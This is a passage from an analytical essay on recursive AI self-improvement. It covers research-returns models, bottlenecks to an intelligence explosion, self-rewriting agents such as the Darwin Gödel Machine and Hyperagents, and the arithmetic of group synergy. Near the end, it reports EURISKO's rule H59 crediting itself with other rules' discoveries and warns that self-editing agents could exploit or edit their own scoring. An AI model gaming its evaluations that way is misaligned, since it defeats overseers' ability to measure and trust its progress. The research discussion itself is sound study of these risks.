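This evidence shows that $\beta$ is above zero, but the dispute is about whether $\beta$ exceeds $\lambda$. The chip figures allow a rough estimate. If the growth rate of capability is steady, $R^{\lambda}$ and $A^{\beta}$ must be growing equally fast, which means that

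$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of capability}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of about 5. By this estimate, chip progress would have accelerated sharply if research effort had kept pace with transistor counts. But research effort consisted largely of people and money, which grew much more slowly, so progress didn't accelerate. The economists cited by Thorstad single out chips as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find, but the example therefore doesn't by itself imply that automated research would slow down.

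However, doubling the number of transistors does not double the amount of research done. A more realistic version of the model lets research effort grow as $A^{\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ may be less than 1. Growth then accelerates only if $\varphi\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 5, $\varphi$ would have to be above 0.2. The dispute is therefore as much about how much research effort grows as AI systems improve as it is about how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

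### Whether more computing means more intelligence

Another of Thorstad's arguments is that $\varphi$ is small. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent.

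The strength of this argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are designed so that a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level of play. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his critics to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. One candidate is the length of tasks that AI can complete. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, and that the best systems have since progressed to tasks that take hours or days. But completing longer tasks isn't the same as being more intelligent, and computing power grew exponentially over the same period.

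Thorstad also asks whether fast growth would last. In 1960, one well-known model of world population projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted the trend at the time, but demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. He finds the same weakness in two arguments for an intelligence explosion:

- The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers make proportionally better designs, and pointed out that the computer pioneer Alan Turing achieved far more than an average person could have. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available.
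- Bostrom divides the design effort applied to AI by the difficulty of improving it to get the rate of progress. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad accepts several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting some quick improvements, such as training on more data, but finds nothing to show that they would continue for long enough.

Thorstad thinks claims of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, and he is right that a few years of fast progress do not provide it. But he has in mind a machine that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice, after sustained exponential or even faster growth. A system that outperformed large collectives of experts would meet the stricter definition of superintelligence used by Genewein and colleagues, and it might need much less growth.

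### Returns to software research

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth examined diminishing returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while new factories and chips take years to build. Both also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which responds to the argument that ideas get harder to find with estimates of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which it calls the returns to research effort, or $r$.

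If AI systems do all the research, hardware is fixed and research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the cases of 0.2 and −0.2 in the table correspond to $r = 1.2$ and $r = 0.8$. Ho and Whitfill estimated $r$ from historical data on three areas of AI research, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

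These estimates are evidence against the claim that diminishing returns must slow self-improvement, but they do not rule out that outcome. They are very uncertain because they rely on little data and a simplified model. They also come from a period in which people did the research and computing power grew quickly. If some of the apparent gains from research effort came from larger experiments, $r$ could be lower when hardware is fixed.

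A second reply to diminishing returns comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026), which studies economies where research in one field makes research in others more productive. Two feedback loops can then offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. First, progress in one field helps others, as when better software helps to design better chips. Second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth could therefore accelerate even if no field could sustain the acceleration alone. This resembles Drexler's picture of many services improving one another. It also partly answers Vinding, because the loop would include the whole economy, though a loop that includes building factories would be much slower than one confined to software.

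### Bottlenecks and ways round them

Fast progress in most parts of a process may achieve little if one part stays slow. Thorstad gives the example of a program in which 90% of the work can become faster and the rest cannot. However much that 90% speeds up, the whole program can become at most ten times faster.

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind think that AI progress could continue for years without a major obstacle, but also that it could reach its limits by the end of this decade. They discuss several possible obstacles and what might counter them:

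| Bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| High-quality training data run out | Systems generate new data by acting in simulations and the real world |
| Spending on computing hardware stops growing | Better chips and more efficient algorithms keep making the same work cheaper |
| Steady gains in capability need exponentially more computing | AI speeds up AI research |
| Some tasks still need people | Those tasks become more valuable to automate |
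| Current methods reach their limits | Researchers find a new approach |

The answer on hardware spending has the most data behind it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending has grown 2.5-fold a year, computing power per dollar 1.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these increase useful computing power about tenfold a year. Even if spending stopped growing, the other two would sustain the fourfold yearly fall in computing costs mentioned earlier, provided they continued at the same rate without the extra hardware.

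The other answers are weaker. We can't assume that AI will speed up AI research enough, because that is the point in dispute. A strong incentive to automate a task doesn't make it possible, and nobody can schedule the discovery of a new approach. Data that AI systems generate themselves work best where a computer can check the result. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems, whereas biology may need slower and more expensive experiments. The improvements might therefore be concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming.

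Chan and colleagues add two bottlenecks that matter especially for software. The first is the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, though it might if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which is the case. The second bottleneck is time, since a training run can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model, but it is unclear how much progress they could make that way.

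Greater intelligence might also be of limited use. Small errors in a weather forecast grow the further ahead it extends, and a better forecaster can't remove them all without more measurements. Similar limits might apply to predicting societies. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but denies that people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If people differ this much, an AI system could plausibly do better still.

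### How strong the feedback is in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. By this they mean that it would accelerate with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In their calculation, $A$ is the efficiency of AI algorithms, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given capability. Progress accelerates by itself if

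$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varphi > 1$$

They estimated $\lambda/\beta$ with the method applied to chips above. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a ratio of about 1. The condition is then $\varphi > 1$, so research effort must grow at least as fast as efficiency.

To estimate $\varphi$, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about 4.5 points. For $\varphi$ to equal 1, research productivity would have to double over the same 4.5 points, or rise by about 15 per cent per point. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate that it has actually risen by about 9 per cent per point since companies introduced coding agents. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a $\varphi$ of about 0.6.

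So the feedback loop does not yet sustain acceleration, though they think it has been getting stronger. AI progress isn't necessarily slowing now, because companies are still adding computing power and staff.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, including one of tenfold a year for the whole development process. If that estimate is right and the other figures stay the same, $\lambda/\beta$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, which the current 9 per cent already exceeds. A lower estimate, of 2.5-fold a year for the main training stage of the largest models, raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The 9 per cent figure is also uncertain, because it relies heavily on engineers' own impressions. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors,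 calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues similarly think that the productivity gains from automated research are still below the threshold but probably approaching it, and laboratories report that AI does a growing share of their research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, small improvements build on one another from one generation of systems to the next. The pace of progress alone wouldn't reveal when AI had crossed the threshold, because a system can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is below 1.

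Even if progress began to accelerate, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing needs to zero would double the overall efficiency, after which progress would depend entirely on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when it makes an existing model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as with a new model design. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, because many observers think AI has so far collected only the low-hanging fruit of AI research. The spurt might continue if AI improved fast enough to keep making harder discoveries,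 as a stronger robot could reach higher branches.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. The feedback loop of self-improvement requires only the narrow ones. A system specialised in AI design could therefore keep getting better at AI design while its successors improved slowly at medicine or law, perhaps for lack of good data in those fields. This process would lead to a superintelligence only if the better designs also brought broader abilities.

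## Whether programs that rewrite themselves get better at rewriting

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research cover a whole industry, in which people still do much of the work. A program that rewrites its own code is a much smaller version of the same feedback loop, and researchers can run it repeatedly, switch off parts of it and compare the results.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out the strictest design, a program that changes its code only after proving that the change will pay. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. It works like this:

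1. The programmer supplies an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the programmer knows about the environment, and a utility function that defines success and takes the cost of computation into account.
2. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof.
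3. When a proof succeeds, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The machine has to prove that

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

where $u$ is expected future success. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right side already counts any better rewrite that the machine might find later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another one. The proof also has to cover the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. If the axioms are true, the improvement procedure $P$ can only change for the better, which none of the later systems guarantees.

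Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that it will gain without working out how much. Other improvements can't be proved useful because, by Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The machine has to ignore these improvements. Schmidhuber wasn't worried, because people couldn't prove that they were useful either.

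The practical obstacles are more serious. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If there are $K$ possible instructions and the right program is $l$ instructions long, the search can take about $K^l$ times as long as running that program alone. With 10 possible instructions and a program 20 instructions long, the factor is $10^{20}$. Schmidhuber calls the searcher optimal in a technical sense because this factor does not grow with the difficulty of the problem, but a fixed factor of that size still makes the search infeasible.

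It is also unclear what axioms would cover the changes that matter most. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool built for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. At present, people find out whether such a change is an improvement by trying it.

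Later systems therefore relied on experiment instead of proof. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Optimizer, in which a program uses a language model to improve other programs and its own code. They judged each version of this improver by the quality of the solutions it produced. This measure is sensible because an improver can write excellent code for one task and still be poor at improving programs.

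### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps Schmidhuber's aim of a program that rewrites itself, but accepts test results as evidence. It starts with one coding agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. The language model stays fixed, and the rewriting applies to the scaffold. Each round has five steps:

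1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the initial one.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
3. The system uses the parent's logs from earlier tests to propose a new feature. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
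4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent.

The last step lets the system recover from changes that lower its score. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

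Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix problems in real software projects, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. These are the scores of the best agents in large archives, so luck inflates them a little. But chance alone would rarely move a score on 200 tasks by more than about 7 points.

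A human engineer might have made many of the changes. The agents learned to view particular lines of a file and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose the best. The last change raises the score partly by using more computing power on each task, so a comparison at equal computing power would have to give the original agent several attempts too.

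The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the initial agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5. The improvements carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the initial agent.

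The initial scaffold was deliberately simple, so much of the gain came from catching up with known good practice. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent designed by people but remained behind the best commercial ones. The run took about two weeks. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues later reran the design with newer models and, in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), put the cost of a full SWE-bench run at about \$13,000.

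Two controls help to explain the gains. In the first, the initial agent did all the rewriting, even when its descendants had improved. Scores rose at first and then quickly levelled off. Because the rest of the procedure was the same, this suggests that agents in the full system became better at rewriting. One likely reason is that replacing whole files becomes harder as the code grows, and later agents had better editing tools. In the second control, the system had no archive and always rewrote its latest working version, so a bad edit made later progress harder.

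### The fresh-start test

A rising score doesn't by itself show that a program has become better at rewriting. A fixed procedure can produce better and better agents for a long time, as AlphaGo's training did. Agents in an archive also inherit their parents' code, so a high-scoring parent tends to have high-scoring children even if its changes to the code add nothing.

A clearer test gives an early and a late improver the same starting agent. Write $G_k(I, A)$ for the largest gain in score that improver $I$ achieves in $k$ rewrites, starting from agent $A$. If $I_0$ is the first improver, $I_t$ a later one and $A_0$ a fresh starting agent, the later improver is better if

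$$G_k(I_t, A_0) > G_k(I_0, A_0)$$

A comparison of earlier and later improvers has to use the same language model, the same tasks and the same number of rewrites. Otherwise the later improver might score higher because it had a better model, easier tasks or more attempts.

A single pass shows that $P$ has improved at least once. Showing that improvement is accelerating would require comparing several improvers from different stages. If the second is much better than the first but the third is barely better than the second, the process is levelling off, as in Yudkowsky's example of a compiler run on its own code.

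The closest experiment to this test in *Darwin Gödel Machine* is the control that keeps the rewriter fixed. It differs from the test because the two versions of the system soon have different archives, so the early and late rewriters no longer start from the same agents.

### Better selection, more sharing and better evidence

Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's successors changed how the system searches. In 2025 Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piekos and colleagues introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to rewrite by how well their descendants perform. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up the successes and failures of each agent and all its descendants. It then makes a random draw for each agent, with an expected value close to that combined success rate, and uses the draws to choose which agent to rewrite.

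Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 18 of 80, while agent B has solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 52 of 80. A is the better programmer, but B and its descendants together have solved 60 per cent of their tasks, compared with 30 per cent for A and its descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A, whereas the Huxley version would nearly always choose B.

This is closer to selecting for the ability to improve. But B's descendants started from B's code, and later ones did some of the rewriting themselves, so the family's results reflect both B's skill at rewriting and how promising its code was. The fresh-start test separates the two by giving every improver the same code.

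Group-Evolving Agents adds sharing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each branch of the family tree learns only from its own history, so a useful tool can remain in a branch that dies out. Weng and colleagues select two parents at a time and show each the other's code changes, test logs and results. They choose parents with the formula

$$\text{score} = \text{performance} \times \sqrt{\text{novelty}}$$

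where novelty measures how far the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of the most similar agents. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks with a novelty of 0.25 gets 0.25, and beats one that solves 60 per cent with a novelty of 0.09, which gets 0.18.

Each method produced 60 agents in the SWE-bench comparison. The group method scored 71.0 per cent, and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7 per cent. On Polyglot, they scored 88.3 and 68.3 per cent respectively. The best agent from the group method drew on 17 earlier agents and contained eight of the nine most useful tools that Weng and colleagues identified. The best agent from the other method drew on 9 earlier agents and contained five of those tools.

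These figures are good evidence that sharing helps, because both methods used the same models on the same schedule. They don't reliably show how much either method gained from rewriting, since the researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through each run. Part of the rise from 20.0 to 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench came from that change.

Weng and colleagues also damaged some agents' code and counted the rounds needed to repair it. The group method took 1.4 rounds on average and the solitary method took 5. The test measures improvement from the same type of starting point, but it compares a rewriter that has a healthy partner to learn from with one that has none, rather than early rewriters with late ones.

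The Mendel Gödel Machine changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems usually showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The new system may also show it attempts at several tasks, which can reveal a recurring fault, or another agent's attempt at the same task. It reuses these attempts from earlier tests, so it needs no extra testing to get them.

An example shows why this helps. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the fault. If a second task failed for the same reason and uses only four of those parts, the editor can pick from those four, and its chance rises to 1 in 4. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they assume the failures have a common cause.

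Their system raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent by rewriting only the scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9 per cent with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first result shows how much ability a poor scaffold can leave unused. So little of the benchmark now remains unsolved that Polyglot can no longer show whether such systems are still getting better at rewriting.

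These three successors made self-rewriting more productive, but researchers, not the programs, made the changes to the improvement procedure that distinguish them. The researchers chose the new selection rule, introduced the sharing and decided what evidence the agents would see.

### Hyperagents and a direct test

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed program to turn old test logs into instructions for the next rewrite. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that this limits the system to coding, because in other fields an agent can get better at the task without getting better at rewriting itself.

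They combined two agents in one editable program called a hyperagent. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. In the earlier notation, most of $P$ becomes editable along with the methods $M$. The language model, the tests and the rule for selecting parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

On Polyglot the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, reaching 26.7 per cent. The researchers then ran it on two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on tasks the system had not seen.

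| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, but the hyperagents didn't need an engineer to adapt them to each new field. When the researchers kept the first meta agent throughout, the system did significantly worse on both tasks.

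They also ran a fresh-start test. From the earlier runs, they took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, and gave them a new job, improving an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent stayed fixed during the test and had 50 rewrites. The researchers transferred the later meta agent and the later task agent separately as well as together:

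| Improver | Starting agent | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Later | First | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| First | Later | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Later | Later | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

The most important result is in the second row, where the later improver turned the same starting agent into a far better grader than the first improver could. Almost all of the benefit came from the improver, and it carried over to a field the improver had not developed in. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test. But that test was also on grading, so it doesn't show whether a later Darwin Gödel Machine would beat an earlier one at improving coding agents.

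The later meta agents had written their own tools for managing a long project. One tool recorded every version's scores and calculated whether recent versions were better than older ones. Another kept notes for later rounds. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer of papers but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining them. Two versions later, the notes recorded that a correction had gone too far, because the reviewer was now accepting 94 per cent of papers.

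This is the clearest evidence of recursive self-improvement in this family of systems, but the size of the effect is misleading. The language model already had some ability to grade, but the initial grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Once an improver fixed the format, some of that ability showed up in the score. So part of the 0.620 measures how well an improver can notice and repair a broken interface. That skill is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the improver can improve a system that already works.

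The advantage also shrank when the first improver could change. After 200 rewrites, systems that started from the later hyperagents scored 0.640 and systems that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inherited improvements sped up early progress, but there is little sign that they raised the final scores.

Starting from a competent agent is a harder test. The researchers gave a later meta agent an existing human-designed grader and let the system run for 200 rewrites. Accuracy on the complete benchmark rose from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, a real gain over a specialist's design but much smaller than the jump from zero to 0.62. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

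### What a fixed language model allows

In all these systems, the language model interprets the task and writes the code, and the program can rewrite only the scaffold around the model. A better scaffold can make fuller use of the model's existing ability, but only up to a limit. Without a new model, the likely result is a temporary growth spurt of the kind Cunningham and colleagues describe.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) shows this limit most directly. The system uses one fixed model to play text-based games, to rewrite the scaffold that plays them, and to rewrite the strategy for revising that scaffold. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on games of moderate difficulty, but did not improve on a version of *NetHack*, a notoriously hard dungeon game. The model was too weak for that game, so nearly every version failed and the results gave little indication of what to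 change. Rewriting the strategy as well as the scaffold did not solve this problem.

Zhou also cites recent evaluations in which automatically redesigning scaffolds did no better than simpler ways of using more computing power on each task. The redesigned scaffolds often overfitted, doing well on the tasks used to select them and poorly on new ones. The tests on unseen tasks in *Hyperagents* and the transfer results for the Darwin Gödel Machine are evidence that overfitting doesn't explain all of the gain, but part of it could still come from extra attempts.

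The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite the code that trains its language model, but Zhang and colleagues left this out because training is expensive. An experiment that costs \$13,000 with a fixed model would cost far more if every new agent had to train its own.

These systems are also an imperfect test of whether an expert system could improve itself into a superintelligence. The agents specialise in coding or grading, but they rely on a general language model with knowledge of many fields. The experiments show what a specialised program can do to itself with such a model inside it, but not whether it could start the process without one.

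### Why the gains are concentrated in coding

A computer can check the results of coding automatically, and coding is also the skill a program uses to rewrite itself. Few other fields have either advantage, and probably none has both to the same degree.

In 2025, Maxime Robeyns and colleagues built another agent that edits its own code. It improved considerably at software tasks, but they reported little or no benefit on reasoning benchmarks. This would be expected if the rewriting mostly improves tools for finding and changing files, since mathematics questions need few tools and depend on the model's own reasoning.

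The results on paper review show that self-improvement can work outside coding. But the hyperagents still needed a large set of past conference decisions to score themselves against. They learned to predict which papers were accepted, and a system that did this perfectly would reproduce the reviewers' mistakes.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 recent papers and found the same dependence throughout the field. Nearly all the work is what they call bounded, meaning a system improves against a fixed external standard. Results are strongest where formal checking is possible and weakest where a model judges its own work. The survey is a sample, and one person checked the classification, so this pattern matters more than the exact proportions. Some researchers now let the evaluator change along with the agent, which removes the fixed standard but makes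 progress harder to measure.

### Compared with EURISKO

Language models have largely removed the difficulty Lenat's programs had with editing long code. In its SWE-bench run, Group-Evolving Agents added 9,663 lines of code over the eight rewrites that led to its best agent, which still worked. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose authors include Schmidhuber, explains that natural language greatly narrows the search for workable changes.

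Lenat believed that EURISKO also had too little knowledge. Today's agents begin with far more, but they can't add to the model's own knowledge. They store new lessons in notes and code, as EURISKO stored rules, and the model has to reread them each time. Some of the lessons are similar. EURISKO's rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions and the hyperagent's note about an excessive correction both record a bad edit so that the program won't repeat it.

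EURISKO and the newer systems differ most in who judges the results. Ren and colleagues stress how heavily EURISKO relied on its user's judgement, while the newer systems can run for days on test scores alone. People now choose the tests beforehand instead of judging each change, which takes less work but makes the system only as good as those tests. A coding benchmark can measure only a narrow range of skill, as EURISKO's simulated battles did.

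Lenat had to protect part of EURISKO's code after the rule H59 credited itself with other rules' discoveries. In the newer systems, the agents similarly can't rewrite the tests or the archive. In *Hyperagents*, the final test tasks were also hidden from the agents, although Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that a program could still exploit weaknesses in the scores used during training. They report preliminary experiments in which the system also changed its rule for selecting parents. If later versions can edit the scoring too, their designers will face the same problem Lenat did, with programs that are much better at finding loopholes.

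## How a group can in theory do more than its members

Probability and information theory give fairly exact conditions under which a group can produce results that none of its members could reach alone.

### Beating the average, the best and the sum

Suppose three systems work separately on the same set of problems, and solve 20, 30 and 40 per cent of them. As a group they could pass any of three tests:

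- Weak synergy: the group beats its average member, so it solves more than 30 per cent.
- Strong synergy: the group beats its best member, so it solves more than 40 per cent.
- Superadditivity: the joint result exceeds the sum of the separate results, so the group solves more than 90 per cent.

Weak synergy is of little use to anyone who knows which member is best, because they could give that member all the work. The cooperative route to superintelligence needs at least strong synergy. Superadditivity is usually harder to achieve, and sometimes impossible. If two systems each solve 60 per cent of the problems, for example, a superadditive group would have to solve more than 120 per cent. Superadditivity is easiest to find where the members achieve almost nothing on their own.

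*Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) describes superadditivity as 1 + 1 = 3. Suppose one engineer proposes splitting a job of six welds into two jobs, and another proposes gluing on a piece of trim before the welding. The factory can adopt either idea or both, so two ideas give it three options. Three ideas give seven options, and ten give 1,023. But this counts the options without measuring their value. Some ideas conflict, and someone still has to find out which of the 1,023 combinations work.

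A group also tends to use more resources than one member. If three systems beat one, it may be because they had three times the computing power. A comparison that gives the single system as much computing power as the whole group rules out this explanation.

### Specialists who fill one another's gaps

Suppose a task needs three skills, and each of three specialists succeeds at its own skill with probability 0.9 and at the other two with probability 0.1. If the successes are independent, a specialist working alone completes

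$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.009$$

or 0.9 per cent of tasks. If each does the part it is good at, together they complete $0.9^3$, or 72.9 per cent. The sum of the three separate results is only 2.7 per cent, so the group is strongly superadditive.

Giving a lone specialist as much compute as the group makes little difference here. Even if it could recognise a correct result and retry until it got one, it would need about 22 attempts at each unfamiliar skill to raise its chance of success to 90 per cent, whereas the group needs only three attempts in total. If the specialist fails because it lacks some knowledge, repeated attempts may not help at all.

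The group depends on something assigning the work correctly. If an orchestrator gave the three parts to the three specialists at random, they would complete only about 13 per cent of tasks. Passing work along also causes losses. With two hand-offs that each succeed 80 per cent of the time, the rate falls to

$$0.9^3 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.47$$

A general system with a success rate of only 78 per cent at each of the three skills would do as well as that group without any hand-offs. The losses grow with the length of the task. For a task with ten skills and nine such hand-offs, the specialists' success rate is under 5 per cent. If the group could detect a failed hand-off and repeat it once, each hand-off would succeed 96 per cent of the time, and the success rate for the three-skill task would rise to about 67 per cent.

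Whether a group of specialists outperforms a general system therefore depends on how much better the specialists are and how much they lose by working together. The patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues holds only if the specialists' advantage stays larger than that loss as general systems improve.

### Voters who cancel one another's errors

A group can also gain when all its members attempt the same question. Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

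$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

The group is right more often than any of its members because a minority's errors don't affect the outcome. But the same arithmetic makes a group of weak voters less accurate than its members. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 32 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure further.

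The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, states that if a group's members are right more than half the time on average, the majority is more likely to be right than an individual of that average ability. This guarantees only weak synergy. Suppose one voter is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent. The majority is right about 79 per cent of the time, better than the average of 70 but worse than the best voter. When the two weaker voters agree against the strong one, the strong one is four times as likely to be right, so the best policy is to ignore the other two.

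The 50 per cent threshold applies to questions with two possible answers. Suppose a question has many possible answers and no two voters ever make the same mistake. Then five voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time will choose the right answer about 71 per cent of the time, because any two who agree must both be right. Voting can therefore work well on a hard calculation, provided that voters who get it wrong rarely give the same wrong answer.

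### Why shared mistakes limit the gain

Real voters often make the same mistakes, especially if they learned from the same sources. Statisticians measure this with the correlation between the voters' errors, $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always fail together. Averaging the answers of $n$ equally correlated members reduces random error only as much as averaging

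$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent members would. Ten voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. However many members the group adds, the effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, which in this case is 2.

In a simple model of majority voting, all the voters copy a single opinion with probability $\rho$ and otherwise decide independently. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time and $\rho$ is 0.5, a majority of five is right about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if they always decided independently. Even an infinite number of voters would reach only 85 per cent, because half the time the group is no better than one voter.

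The ceiling assumes that correlation stays the same as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let it depend on the size of the group:

$$\rho_n = c\,n^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 0, the effective size can't exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the group. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the group. Adding more copies of one system should lead to the first case, which Bertalanič and Fortuna also found in most of their debates among AI agents. New members would have to fail on different questions from the old ones to avoid this limit, which is a reason to prefer systems with different designs or training.

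### What messages can add

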